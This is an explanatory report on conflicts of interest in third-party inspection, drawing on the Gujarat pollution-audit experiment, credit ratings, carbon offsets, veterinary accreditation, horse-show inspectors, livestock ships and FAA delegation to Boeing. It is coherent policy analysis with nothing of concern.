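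Defenders of the fees reply that the money paid for more reviewers. More reviewers can read the same evidence sooner without reading it less carefully. KFF Health News, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, a drop of about 42%. But the deadlines were introduced along with the fees, so the drop doesn't show how much each contributed.

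The researchers largely agree about capacity. Psychiatric Times quotes them as arguing that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. On this view, the risk comes from the deadlines attached to the money. No law obliges the FDA to meet its targets, but an agency that often missed them would struggle to persuade companies to support the next renewal. Congress could reduce that pressure by keeping the fees and loosening the deadlines when the law comes up for renewal in 2027.

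## What happens when the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector

A drug company pays the FDA for its review but cannot hire a different agency next time. In many markets, the inspected party both chooses and pays the inspector, as motorists do with the MOT test. When the inspector has bad news, she has to give it to the person who decides whether to use her again.

### A model of the inspector's choice

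Suppose an inspector finds that a client's plant breaks the standard and has to decide whether to pass it anyway. A false pass raises her chance of being rehired by p, and the client's future business is worth V, so on average she gains pV. But there is a chance q that someone detects the false pass, and then she loses L, perhaps through a fine or the loss of her accreditation. If only money matters to her, she resists the false pass when

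qL ≥ pV

Suppose V is $50,000, p is 0.4 and L is $100,000. The false pass is then worth $20,000 to her, and q must reach 0.2 to deter her, or one detection for every five false passes. If she has only $40,000 to lose, q must reach 0.5. If she has less than $20,000 to lose, even certain detection will not deter her.

If someone else assigns the inspector at random, the client cannot reward her with repeat business, and p falls to zero. But if she earns a flat fee, she can still save money by skipping the inspection and inventing the results. To prevent that, qL must also exceed the cost of doing the work. If an honest inspection costs $5,000, q must be above 0.05, which is much easier to achieve than 0.2 but still requires somebody to check her work. Even under random assignment, the client can also offer her a bribe, which increases her gain from a false pass.

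### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in this experiment each hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

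The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the samples.

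Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for this kind of audit. They randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

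1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. This was enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
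4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The table shows the share of readings, across all pollutants, that met the legal standard.

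| | Old rules: plant chose and paid | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to the back-check | about 56% | about 62% |
| Falsely reported as compliant | about 29% | about 5% |

The difference between the first two rows, shown in the last row, fell by about 80%. If auditors sometimes reported a clean plant as dirty, the true number of false passes would be slightly higher in both groups.

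Under the old rules, auditors also reported suspiciously many plants just below the legal limit. For suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in a plant's smoke, they put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the back-checks put only 19% there. The back-checks found many more plants over the limit, but also more plants far below it. Auditors had no reason to hide a very clean result, so it seems that they often just wrote down a number that would not attract attention. Under the new rules, the share they reported just below the limit fell to 39%, against 14% in the back-checks, so some false reporting continued.

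In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old-rules group accounted for part of the estimated fall, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

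The share of readings that met the standard barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the board seldom closed a plant or threatened to do so for slightly exceeding a limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. If the board had ignored the reports, better audits would probably have changed very little.

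The researchers' report for one of their funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), puts the extra cost of a proper audit at about $400 per plant per year and the cost of back-checks at about $180. In their journal article, they estimate total costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. However, the benefits are based on what China and Colombia charge companies for similar pollution, and the costs include only part of what plants spent on cleaning up. According to the report, the data cannot rule out a net benefit of zero.

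That report also gives early results from a second experiment, in which the board's own staff inspected some plants more often. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year and citations for violations more than doubled, but pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated fall was 0.1 standard deviations, though this was uncertain enough that the true effect could have been as large as that of the audit reform.

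### Which of the four changes did the work?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes because every plant under the new rules got all of them. To do that, the researchers would have needed more groups of plants, such as one with assigned auditors but no back-checks and another with back-checks but no assigned auditors. They judged that 473 plants were too few for that.

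The changes also depend on one another. Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, but if nobody checks the readings, the auditor can invent them and keep the fee. With back-checks but no random assignment, a plant can still look for an auditor known to be lenient. And if the fee does not cover the cost of laboratory tests, an assigned auditor loses money by being honest.

Rough arithmetic suggests how the package could work with fairly mild penalties. The researchers estimate that travel and sampling cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant. With three visits a year and a 20% chance of a back-check each time, the chance of at least one back-check is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If a back-check always exposed invented readings, an auditor would need to lose about 53,000 rupees if caught, a little more than the fee for one plant, to make taking real readings worthwhile.

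Two findings give some indication of what individual changes did. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. But the bonus applied to all the new-rules plants at once, so something else happening at the same time could have caused the rise. Also, after an unexpected back-check at a plant under the old rules, an auditor's reports on such plants became more accurate. The researchers treat this evidence as tentative.

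A more recent experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, separates the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying. Participants playing auditors were more lenient when a supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially when the evidence suggested poor working conditions. When the supplier only paid, they were no more lenient. The lenient auditors did not believe that the supplier's conditions were better. They seem to have been returning a favour, which the model leaves out because it includes only financial motives. If the result holds outside the experiment, a regulator could leave the cost with industry and remove only its choice of inspector. Duflo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for Gujarat, in which the board would charge the plants and assign the auditors.

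### Who pays for bond ratings

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for these grades, but the agencies later began to charge issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the change in 1974, four years after its rival Moody's, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). For those four years, S&P charged investors while Moody's charged issuers, often for rating the same bond.

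This let the researchers use Moody's as a benchmark. The journal version, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012), finds that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds on which S&P could expect a larger fee or whose issuers were less creditworthy, the cases where an issuer's money would be most tempting.

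This comparison can't show whether the ratings were accurate, whereas the back-checks in the Gujarat experiment measured what plants emitted. S&P and Moody's could agree and both be wrong, and S&P may have been too strict when investors paid. Default rates are a better test of accuracy, and *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) uses them to compare companies by how long they had been with their rating agency. Companies with longer relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but they did not default less often. Investors also paid less for their bonds, which suggests that investors did not fully trust the ratings.

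The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings. It points out that higher-rated bonds defaulted less often than lower-rated ones even during the 2008–09 financial crisis, including among mortgage securities. But this shows only that the agencies put the bonds in the right order. If they had rated every bond one grade too high, the order would have been the same, but an investor who relied on the top grade would have taken on too much risk.

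A better defence is that investors also have reasons to want inflated ratings. Some face rules that make risky bonds expensive to hold, so they benefit from bonds that have safe ratings but high yields. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, finds that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Changing who pays therefore helps only if the new payer wants an accurate rating.

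### Car emissions and factory audits

In many places, private garages test car emissions and, like MOT garages, want motorists to come back. Thomas Hubbard studied this market in California and reported in a 2002 article in the *Journal of Law and Economics* that motorists were about 30% more likely to return to a garage where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. This is direct evidence that p in the model is above zero, but it does not show how many of the passes were false.

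In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Paulina Oliva looked for false passes in Mexico City's car emissions tests. A tester could take a reading from a clean car and record it as the result for a dirty one, which would make consecutive results more alike than they should be. She estimated that nearly one in ten owners of older cars had paid a bribe, typically about $20, to pass. Even if the city assigned cars to testing centres at random, this kind of bribery would still be possible unless the city also checked the testers.

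Clothing brands and other companies use private "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers' factories meet rules on child labour, working hours and safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Because they had at least two audits of every factory, they could compare results for the same factory when different parties paid for the audit.

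The auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They also reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. The researchers accounted for how many times the factory had been audited, so factories improving over time does not fully explain the second result. But a factory might still have fixed the particular problems that the returning auditor tended to look for.

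The effect of payment is small next to the one in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands, not the suppliers, nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid had much less power to shop around for a lenient auditor. The 8% is still more than expected from the experiment on choosing and paying, where payment alone made no difference. Perhaps a real auditing company hopes to sell other services to a supplier that pays it, which is harder to reproduce in an experiment. Without back-checks, though, nobody knows how many violations the factories had.

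### Carbon-offset auditors

A company can buy carbon credits to pay for emission cuts elsewhere instead of cutting its own. The credits come from projects such as forest protection, and a registry issues them after an auditor reviews the project. According to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), the project's developer hires the auditor, who must be accredited by the registry.

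Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles examined 95 carbon offset projects on the largest registry, Verra, that earlier research had found to greatly overstate their benefits. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) and the climate news outlet Drilled, 21 of Verra's 33 active approved auditors (64%) had worked on at least one of these projects. The projects had gone through 305 audits in total. Coglianese and Giles blame the system in which developers select and pay auditors, and Giles told Mongabay that "the point is not to blame auditors".

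Verra objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers picked 95 projects they already knew to be bad out of 2,485. This is a fair objection to using the study to estimate how often audits fail, because an auditor that works on many projects could easily turn up among the 95 even if it made few mistakes. The study also has no comparison group of auditors chosen by someone other than the inspected party, so it can't show how much of the failure came from the conflict of interest. It does show that repeated audits, followed by Verra's own review, failed to stop these 95 projects from issuing too many credits. *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) gives wider evidence of a problem, reporting that more than 80% of all issued credits might not reflect real reductions.

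Random assignment would probably help less with forest carbon offsets than it did in Gujarat. To judge a forest project, an auditor has to estimate how many trees people would have cut down without it. The researchers argue that no measurement can settle this, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*. A second auditor can check the first one's assumptions but cannot measure what would have happened, so the chance of proving a report false is low, whoever chose the auditor.

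### Reputation, liability and the choice of inspector

The usual defence of letting clients choose is that an inspector needs a good reputation. If people find out that her certificates are worthless, nobody will pay for them. This works when the people who rely on the certificate can tell good inspectors from bad ones and can act on that knowledge. A bank, for example, might charge a company more to borrow if the company's auditor is disreputable.

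In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But many of the auditors whom the board considered most reputable told the researchers that they had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. The plants were the customers, and most had little use for an accurate report. The board could have used accurate reports, but it considered the audits so unreliable that it barely looked at them.

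The bond studies offer more support for this defence. S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was strongest, so something, perhaps its reputation, seems to have restrained it elsewhere. But *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a research review by Short and Toffel, concludes that inspectors tend to be more lenient when they face more competition. A dissatisfied client can easily find another inspector when there are many.

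Liability is another possible restraint, since an inspector who has to pay for the harm caused by a false pass has more to lose. In the model, a large enough L can make up for a small chance of detection. With pV at $20,000 and a 2% chance of detection, L would have to be $1 million. But a small audit firm may not have $1 million, and if it goes bankrupt it won't pay the rest. Decertification was already a severe penalty in Gujarat, but it did little good while hardly anyone was checking. People living near a polluting plant would also find it hard to prove that a false report had harmed them.

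The argument that clients know which inspector best suits the job is stronger. A chemical plant may know which auditors understand its equipment, and a randomly assigned auditor might miss a problem that a specialist would see. The factory audits show that skill matters. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, so about four extra courses were associated with as large a difference as who paid for the audit.

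However, the client's knowledge helps the public only if the client uses it to find a stricter inspector, and the client can also use it to find one who will overlook a particular fault. A regulator can keep most of the benefit by assigning inspectors at random from a list of people qualified for that type of plant. Where an inspector needs a long time to learn the client's business, as in financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning her for several years instead of one.

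### The plan to assign credit-rating agencies

Random assignment is rare. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The United States had come close to creating an exception for credit ratings in 2010.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to stop issuers from choosing which agency first rated such securities. A new board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, would have assigned the agency instead. The issuer would still have paid and could have bought additional ratings from agencies of its choice.

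The final version of the law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study an assignment system before deciding whether to set one up. SEC staff published their study in December 2012, and the SEC held a public discussion in May 2013, but it did not create the system, and issuers still choose and pay the rating agencies. In 2014 the SEC adopted narrower rules, one of which bars people who sell a rating agency's services from taking part in its ratings.

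Opponents of the plan argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have little reason to do it well. The model partly supports this argument, since a flat fee rewards an inspector for doing as little as possible. Gujarat addressed the problem by back-checking the auditors and paying the accurate ones more, and Franken's board could have considered an agency's past performance when assigning work.

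But a rating agency's performance is much harder to judge than a pollution auditor's. A back-check in Gujarat typically took place ten days after the audit and measured the same chimney. A rating is a forecast that may take years to test, and a safe-looking bond can default through bad luck. If an agency claims that only 1% of a group of bonds will default and the true figure is 2%, the board would need results for hundreds of bonds to be reasonably sure that the agency had been too generous.

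## Private veterinarians and inspectors in animal health

An American farmer who sells a cow to a buyer in another state picks and pays the veterinarian who certifies that the cow is healthy, much as a bond issuer picks the agency that rates its bonds. But the veterinarian signs on the government's behalf, and the government can take away the veterinarian's right to sign.

### The US accreditation programme

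The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began accrediting private veterinarians in 1921 so that they could help its own staff control animal disease, according to *More Information About NVAP*, published by the USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). In 1992 APHIS, which runs the scheme, set up the National Veterinary Accreditation Program (NVAP), a national programme with standard procedures, but veterinarians still need authorisation state by state.

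The Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, put the number of accredited veterinarians at about 70,000 out of roughly 108,000 in the country. This is the latest official count, but the number has probably not changed much since. The Federal Register's *Notice of Request for Revision to and Extension of Approval* (2023) estimated that there would be about 24,820 application forms a year, or some 74,000 over the three years between renewals, including first-time applications. APHIS itself had 5,884 permanent full-time employees in September 2025, according to USDA's budget notes for 2027, and many of them work on plants or wildlife.

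A 2009 APHIS rule split accreditation into two categories. Category I covers cats, dogs and most other animals that pose little threat to livestock. Category II covers all animals, and a veterinarian needs it to certify farm animals, horses or birds. APHIS had first proposed to separate companion animals from the rest. It instead based the categories on the diseases an animal can spread, because a pet parrot can give avian influenza to poultry and a pot-bellied pig catches the same diseases as a farm pig. A Category I veterinarian may still treat a sick horse but may not sign its official papers.

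To become accredited, a veterinarian needs a degree, a licence in the state where she will work (with narrow exceptions), initial training and a state orientation course. State officials have 14 days to endorse or object to her application, and APHIS then decides. Under the current rules, eCFR's *Requirements and Standards for Accredited Veterinarians*, she must renew every three years, after three units of further training for Category I or six for Category II. The training is free, but Miller (2025), in *National Veterinary Accreditation Program*, reported that USDA had suspended classroom sessions that year for lack of money, leaving only the online modules.

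An accredited veterinarian needs separate authorisation for each additional state, though APHIS's *National Veterinary Accreditation Program (NVAP) Renewal Instructions* say that one renewal covers them all. When someone suggested a single national authorisation, APHIS replied that the orientation courses cover diseases specific to each state.

In most cases, only accredited veterinarians may prepare the health certificates that animals need to cross state or national borders. Only they may test for diseases with a government control programme, such as brucellosis and tuberculosis, and in some states only they may vaccinate against rabies. Full-time federal and state veterinarians can do this work without accreditation.

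### A cow crosses a state line

Suppose a farmer in Wisconsin sells a three-year-old dairy cow to a farm in a state that requires a recent negative tuberculosis test.

1. Federal rules require a certificate of veterinary inspection and an official ear tag, which since November 2024 must be readable electronically as well as by eye. The destination state adds the tuberculosis test.
2. The farmer calls a veterinarian, probably the one who already treats his herd. She must have Category II accreditation and authorisation for Wisconsin.
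3. She injects tuberculin, an extract of tuberculosis bacteria, into the fold of skin under the cow's tail and returns three days later to feel for swelling. If she finds any, she reports it, and a government veterinarian does a follow-up test.
4. She inspects the cow somewhere with enough room to see how it walks and breathes. She must do this herself, no more than ten days before she signs. If she inspects the whole herd at least once every 30 days, the limit rises to 30 days from the third inspection.
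5. She enters the cow's identity, the test results and the dates, and signs. The certificate is valid for 30 days from the inspection. She sends a copy to Wisconsin's animal health officials, who forward it to the destination state.
6. The farmer pays her.

USDA and the destination state share lead responsibility here, while the farmer is responsible for funding and the veterinarian for implementation. If the cow were going abroad, APHIS would usually have to endorse the certificate too, for a fee. APHIS's *Veterinary Services User Fee Rates To Remain Unchanged for FY 2026* kept those fees at their existing level. The endorsement lets a government veterinarian catch a missing test or a wrong date, but she normally sees only the papers.

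*National Veterinary Accreditation Program*, the text of APHIS's 2009 rules, sets out how the agency can punish a veterinarian who breaks the rules. APHIS usually starts with a written notice and an informal meeting, which may end in dismissal of the case, a warning or an agreed suspension. Otherwise it can file a formal complaint. If it has reason to believe that the veterinarian knowingly broke the law, it can suspend her immediately while the case continues. She can ask for a hearing.

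A veterinarian whose accreditation is suspended for less than six months gets it back automatically. After a longer suspension, she must first retake an orientation course. If APHIS revokes her accreditation, she must wait at least two years to reapply. She loses her accreditation automatically if she is convicted of a crime connected with her accredited work. Knowingly signing a false certificate can also bring civil or criminal penalties.

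### Why governments use private veterinarians

APHIS's *NVAP Reference Guide* says that the agency depends on accredited veterinarians for many of its programmes. These veterinarians already visit farms all over the country, so the government does not have to send an employee to examine a single animal. It would also struggle to hire enough veterinarians of its own. *Strengthening Rural Federal Veterinary Capacity*, from the National Association of Federal Veterinarians, reports that 11% to 19% of veterinary posts in USDA's food safety service are vacant and that starting pay is $20,000 to $30,000 below private practice. The association represents the veterinarians whose pay it wants to raise. The posts are in meat inspection, but other government employers recruit from the same profession.

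Private veterinarians also provide extra capacity in an outbreak. APHIS can quickly authorise them to work in new states, and those it hires full-time for the emergency can work in any state without separate accreditation. This extra capacity is limited because a veterinarian who visits infected farms may have to stay away from her other clients.

The third reason is that the herd's own veterinarian knows what is normal for the herd and is the first person the farmer calls when an animal falls ill. She must immediately report any suspected case of a disease that is under a control programme or not known to exist in the country.

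That duty can put her in conflict with her client. Suppose her practice earns $30,000 a year from the herd and she thinks that reporting a swelling would raise the chance of losing that year's work by 30 percentage points. Ignoring it is then worth an expected $9,000 to her, far more than the fee for one certificate. If losing her accreditation would cost her $100,000, the chance of detection must be at least 9% to deter her. Engineering colleges in Gujarat re-examined a sample of factories, but the accreditation rules do not require anyone to do the same with certified cows. APHIS investigates allegations, but a false certificate may come to light only if the disease appears later and officials trace it back.

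A farmer sometimes wants a thorough veterinarian, because an undiagnosed disease could spread through the rest of his herd, and a buyer might sue him if sold a sick animal. He has the least reason to want one when a positive test would cost him more than the disease does, for example because officials would quarantine the farm. In those cases the government has the most reason to choose the tester itself or to repeat some of the tests.

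### Three kinds of public–private partnership

The World Organisation for Animal Health, an intergovernmental body that sets international standards for animal disease control, sorts partnerships between veterinary authorities and the private sector into three types.

| Type | Who initiates it | Who funds it | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Government | Mainly government, sometimes with fees from users | Government pays private veterinarians to vaccinate cattle |
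| Collaborative | Government and producers together | Both, in money or in staff and facilities | Government and an industry body run an export health programme |
| Transformative | Usually a company, with the government's approval | Mainly the company or other private investors | A company builds veterinary services in a region that has few, partly to create a market |

Australia's cost-sharing agreement for disease outbreaks fits the collaborative type. US accreditation is closest to the transactional type because the government started it and defines the work, although the animal's owner pays for most certificates. The typology also doesn't cover whether the government or the farmer chooses the individual veterinarian.

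### Delegation in the EU and Great Britain

EU Regulation 2017/625, which has applied since December 2019, governs official checks on food, feed, animals and plants. It lets a national authority delegate specified control tasks to an organisation or an individual. The delegation must be in writing and describe the tasks precisely, and whoever receives it must have the right expertise and equipment and no conflicts of interest. An organisation must also have enough qualified staff and be accredited to a relevant international standard, such as the one for inspection bodies, but an individual veterinarian does not need that accreditation.

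Delegates must report their results to the authority regularly and any suspected breach immediately. The authority must audit or inspect them as necessary, and withdraw the delegation without delay if they do the work badly, fail to correct their shortcomings or lose their independence. In general, the authority cannot delegate the decision on what to do about a breach. If a private inspector finds that a farm has broken the rules, for example, the authority decides whether to restrict the farm.

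The regulation also requires member states to charge for certain checks, including inspections in slaughterhouses and of many goods at the border. They can charge up to the cost of the checks or use fixed amounts in the regulation, such as €5 for each adult bovine animal at slaughter. Under the fixed rate, a plant that kills 200 adult cattle in a day would owe €1,000, whether or not the inspector condemned any of them.

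In organic farming, by contrast, EU law allows authorities to delegate even decisions about breaches to private control bodies, and in many member states the farmer chooses and pays the control body. A control body can thus have more power over the farm while depending on it for income. Governments may tolerate this because a false organic label mostly cheats shoppers, whereas a missed case of foot-and-mouth disease can shut down a country's exports.

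In Great Britain, the private veterinarians who do government work are called Official Veterinarians. The government's Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) authorises them for particular tasks, such as testing cattle for tuberculosis or certifying exports, after they pass a course for each kind of work. It can suspend or revoke the authorisation. Like their American counterparts, most also have ordinary clients.

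Who pays for a veterinarian's work depends on the task. An exporter who needs a health certificate hires an Official Veterinarian and pays her directly. For routine tuberculosis testing in England and Wales, the government pays regional contractors, which subcontract much of the work to local practices. A farmer in England who needs an extra test before moving cattle has to pay for it, even if the same veterinarian does the herd's routine tests.

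When the government pays the fee, the fee does not depend on the farmer, but a practice that also treats his animals could still lose his other business. To remove that pressure, the agency would have to send someone from another practice, who would cost more in travel and know the herd less well.

### Inspectors at American horse shows

Some trainers of Tennessee Walking Horses hurt the horses' front legs or hooves, for example with chemicals, to make them lift their feet higher in the show ring. This is called soring. The Horse Protection Act of 1970 bans showing, selling or transporting sore horses.

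Since 1979, USDA has let horse shows use industry inspectors, known as designated qualified persons. Horse industry organisations train and license them under a USDA-certified programme, and the show's management hires them. A show does not have to use one, but doing so reduces its liability. It is then liable only if it ignores what the inspector tells it, rather than for any sore horse it fails to disqualify.

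A 2010 audit of the system by USDA's Inspector General found that federal veterinarians had attended only about 6% of the shows, but the industry's inspectors had issued 49% of their violations at those shows. The inspectors therefore issued about 15 times as many violations per show when a federal veterinarian was present. The effect of being watched may be smaller than that, because the calculation is per show, not per horse, and APHIS may have sent its staff to larger shows or ones with a bad record. But size alone would be unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference.

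The auditors blamed the conflict of interest, because an inspector who disqualified many horses annoyed the people who hired him and was less likely to get work at other shows. Some inspectors also exhibited horses. The auditors found that inspectors sometimes recorded violations under the name of a relative or stable hand so that the person responsible escaped punishment. APHIS could not easily send more of its own people, because the Act authorised only $500,000 a year for the work and the agency's veterinarians met so much hostility that they often brought armed security or police.

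The audit recommended replacing the industry's inspectors with independent accredited veterinarians. In 2021, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also recommended leaving the examinations to veterinarians. USDA finalized rules making this change in 2017 and 2024, but neither took effect, according to Humane World for Animals' *USDA proposes sweeping rollback of protections against cruel practice of horse soring* (2026). The group campaigns against soring and has sued USDA for shelving protections.

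Under the 2024 rule, APHIS would train and authorise the inspectors itself, preferably choose veterinarians, and screen them for conflicts of interest. This would take licensing away from the industry, but show managers could still choose among the authorised inspectors rather than have them assigned at random. The rule also banned pads and certain devices on Tennessee Walking Horses and introduced a new way of identifying soring from the skin.

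Horse show organisers sued in Texas, and on 31 January 2025 a federal district court struck down the blanket ban on equipment because it went beyond APHIS's powers. The court also struck down the skin test and the appeal procedures because they did not give owners due process, but it upheld the replacement of the industry's inspectors (APHIS, *Horse Protection Amendments; Further Postponement of Regulations*, 2026).

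APHIS postponed most of the rule to April 2025, and then to February 2026. When it asked whether to wait longer, it received 6,124 comments. More than 5,000 people sent versions of a letter opposing any further delay, while many of the people and organisations subject to the rules supported a delay.

In June 2025, a second lawsuit challenged the older rules still in force, including the "scar rule", under which certain scars or inflammation on both front legs count as evidence of soring. In August, the court temporarily barred USDA from enforcing the disputed rules against the people and the show organisation that had sued, and APHIS decided not to enforce them against anyone else. In November, a House committee directed the agency to withdraw the 2024 rule.

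In January 2026, APHIS postponed the rule to the end of the year, arguing that shows would have no qualified inspectors to hire if it took effect. The agency had trained only 17 of the new inspectors, whereas the industry had licensed more than 60, and the training had covered provisions that the court later struck down. The shortage was real, but APHIS had made recruitment harder by repeatedly postponing the programme.

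On 13 November 2026, USDA proposed to abandon the change. *USDA moves to scrap controversial 2024 Horse Protection Act rules* (Crnkovic) reports that the industry would keep training and licensing inspectors, but USDA would screen them for conflicts of interest, monitor their work more closely and have experienced equine veterinarians test their competence. USDA would also drop the scar rule and add blood tests for drugs that hide pain. The public has until 14 December to comment. Meanwhile, the department has postponed the rest of the 2024 rule for another year, according to *USDA Delays Remaining Horse-Protection Reforms Until December 2027* (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026).

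APHIS's *USDA proposes strengthening Horse Protection Act enforcement* presents the proposal as closer oversight of the industry's inspectors. Humane World for Animals calls it a return to a failed system of self-policing. Inspectors would still depend on the industry for work, so the proposal relies on making them more likely to be caught if they pass a horse that should fail. The audit suggests this can work, because the industry's inspectors found far more violations when federal staff were watching. But it would require federal staff at much more than 6% of shows, or another check that inspectors fear as much.

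The proposal would also require two USDA veterinarians to examine a horse independently and agree before the agency reported a violation. If each veterinarian correctly identifies 80% of sore horses and wrongly accuses 10% of sound ones, and their errors are unrelated, requiring agreement would reduce false accusations from 10% to 1% of sound horses but increase the share of sore horses missed from 20% to 36%. It would also double the number of veterinarians needed for each horse.

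### Veterinarians on Australian livestock ships

Australia exports live sheep and cattle by sea. The federal agriculture department accredits veterinarians for the trade, and the exporter hires and pays them. On board, the veterinarian treats sick animals for the exporter and reports the animals' condition and the number of deaths to the department. The department can check this work less easily than a farm veterinarian's, because the ship is at sea for weeks and the crew throws dead animals overboard.

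In August 2017, the *Awassi Express* left Fremantle for the Persian Gulf with about 64,000 sheep. About 2,400 (3.8%) died, mostly from heat stress. A trainee officer, Faisal Ullah, filmed sheep panting and lying in deep manure, and Australian television showed his footage in April 2018.

The department already knew how many sheep had died, so the case does not show that the ship's veterinarian hid the deaths. The exporter had to notify the department because more than 2% of the cargo had died, and the department had investigated. But it did not suspend the exporter's licence until June 2018, after the broadcast. The footage showed how the surviving sheep had suffered, which the death count did not measure.

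Some evidence suggests that veterinarians who reported bad conditions put their careers at risk. Lynn Simpson sailed on dozens of livestock voyages before she took a post in the department, where she wrote a critical report on conditions aboard. The department removed her from the post after the report became public. She says officials told her that the industry would not work with her. If so, exporters could influence a veterinarian's career even when the government was paying her.

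The Australian government commissioned two reviews. Michael McCarthy, a veterinarian, examined sheep exports during the northern summer and recommended in May 2018 that the rules aim to prevent heat stress rather than rely on the number of deaths. Philip Moss, a former integrity commissioner, examined the regulator and found that its focus on helping trade had weakened its oversight. On his recommendation, the government created an independent Inspector-General in 2019 to review how the department regulates live exports.

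The department also lowered the reporting threshold for sheep deaths to 1%, gave sheep more space and stopped shipments to the Middle East in the hottest months. From April 2018, it placed its own observers on ships. Exporters still paid for the observers but could not choose them, as in the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues recommended for Gujarat. The observers worked alongside the exporter's veterinarian, which gave the department a second account of the voyage. The pandemic interrupted these placements in 2020, and the department had to rely on people the exporters employed.

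In 2024, Parliament voted to end live sheep exports by sea from 1 May 2028. The ban does not cover cattle, so exporters will still hire veterinarians for cattle ships.

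## Delegated inspection in aviation, medical devices, building and accounting

The observers on Australian livestock ships were independent of the exporter whose animals they watched. In United States aircraft certification, by contrast, many of the inspectors are employees of the manufacturer. European medical-device certifiers are separate companies, but the manufacturer hires them. Developers of tall residential buildings in England can no longer choose their inspector.

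### Aviation: inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, approves aircraft in stages. It issues a type certificate for a design that meets the safety rules, and a production certificate to a manufacturer that can build that design reliably. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

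The FAA delegates much of this work through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Boeing's ODA unit had more than 1,000 employees working on the FAA's behalf, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA extends program allowing Boeing to perform certain tasks* (2025). Other Boeing engineers design and test a system, and a member of the unit decides whether the results show that it meets the rules. Boeing pays the unit's members, but they legally represent the FAA when they make these findings. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and audits the unit.

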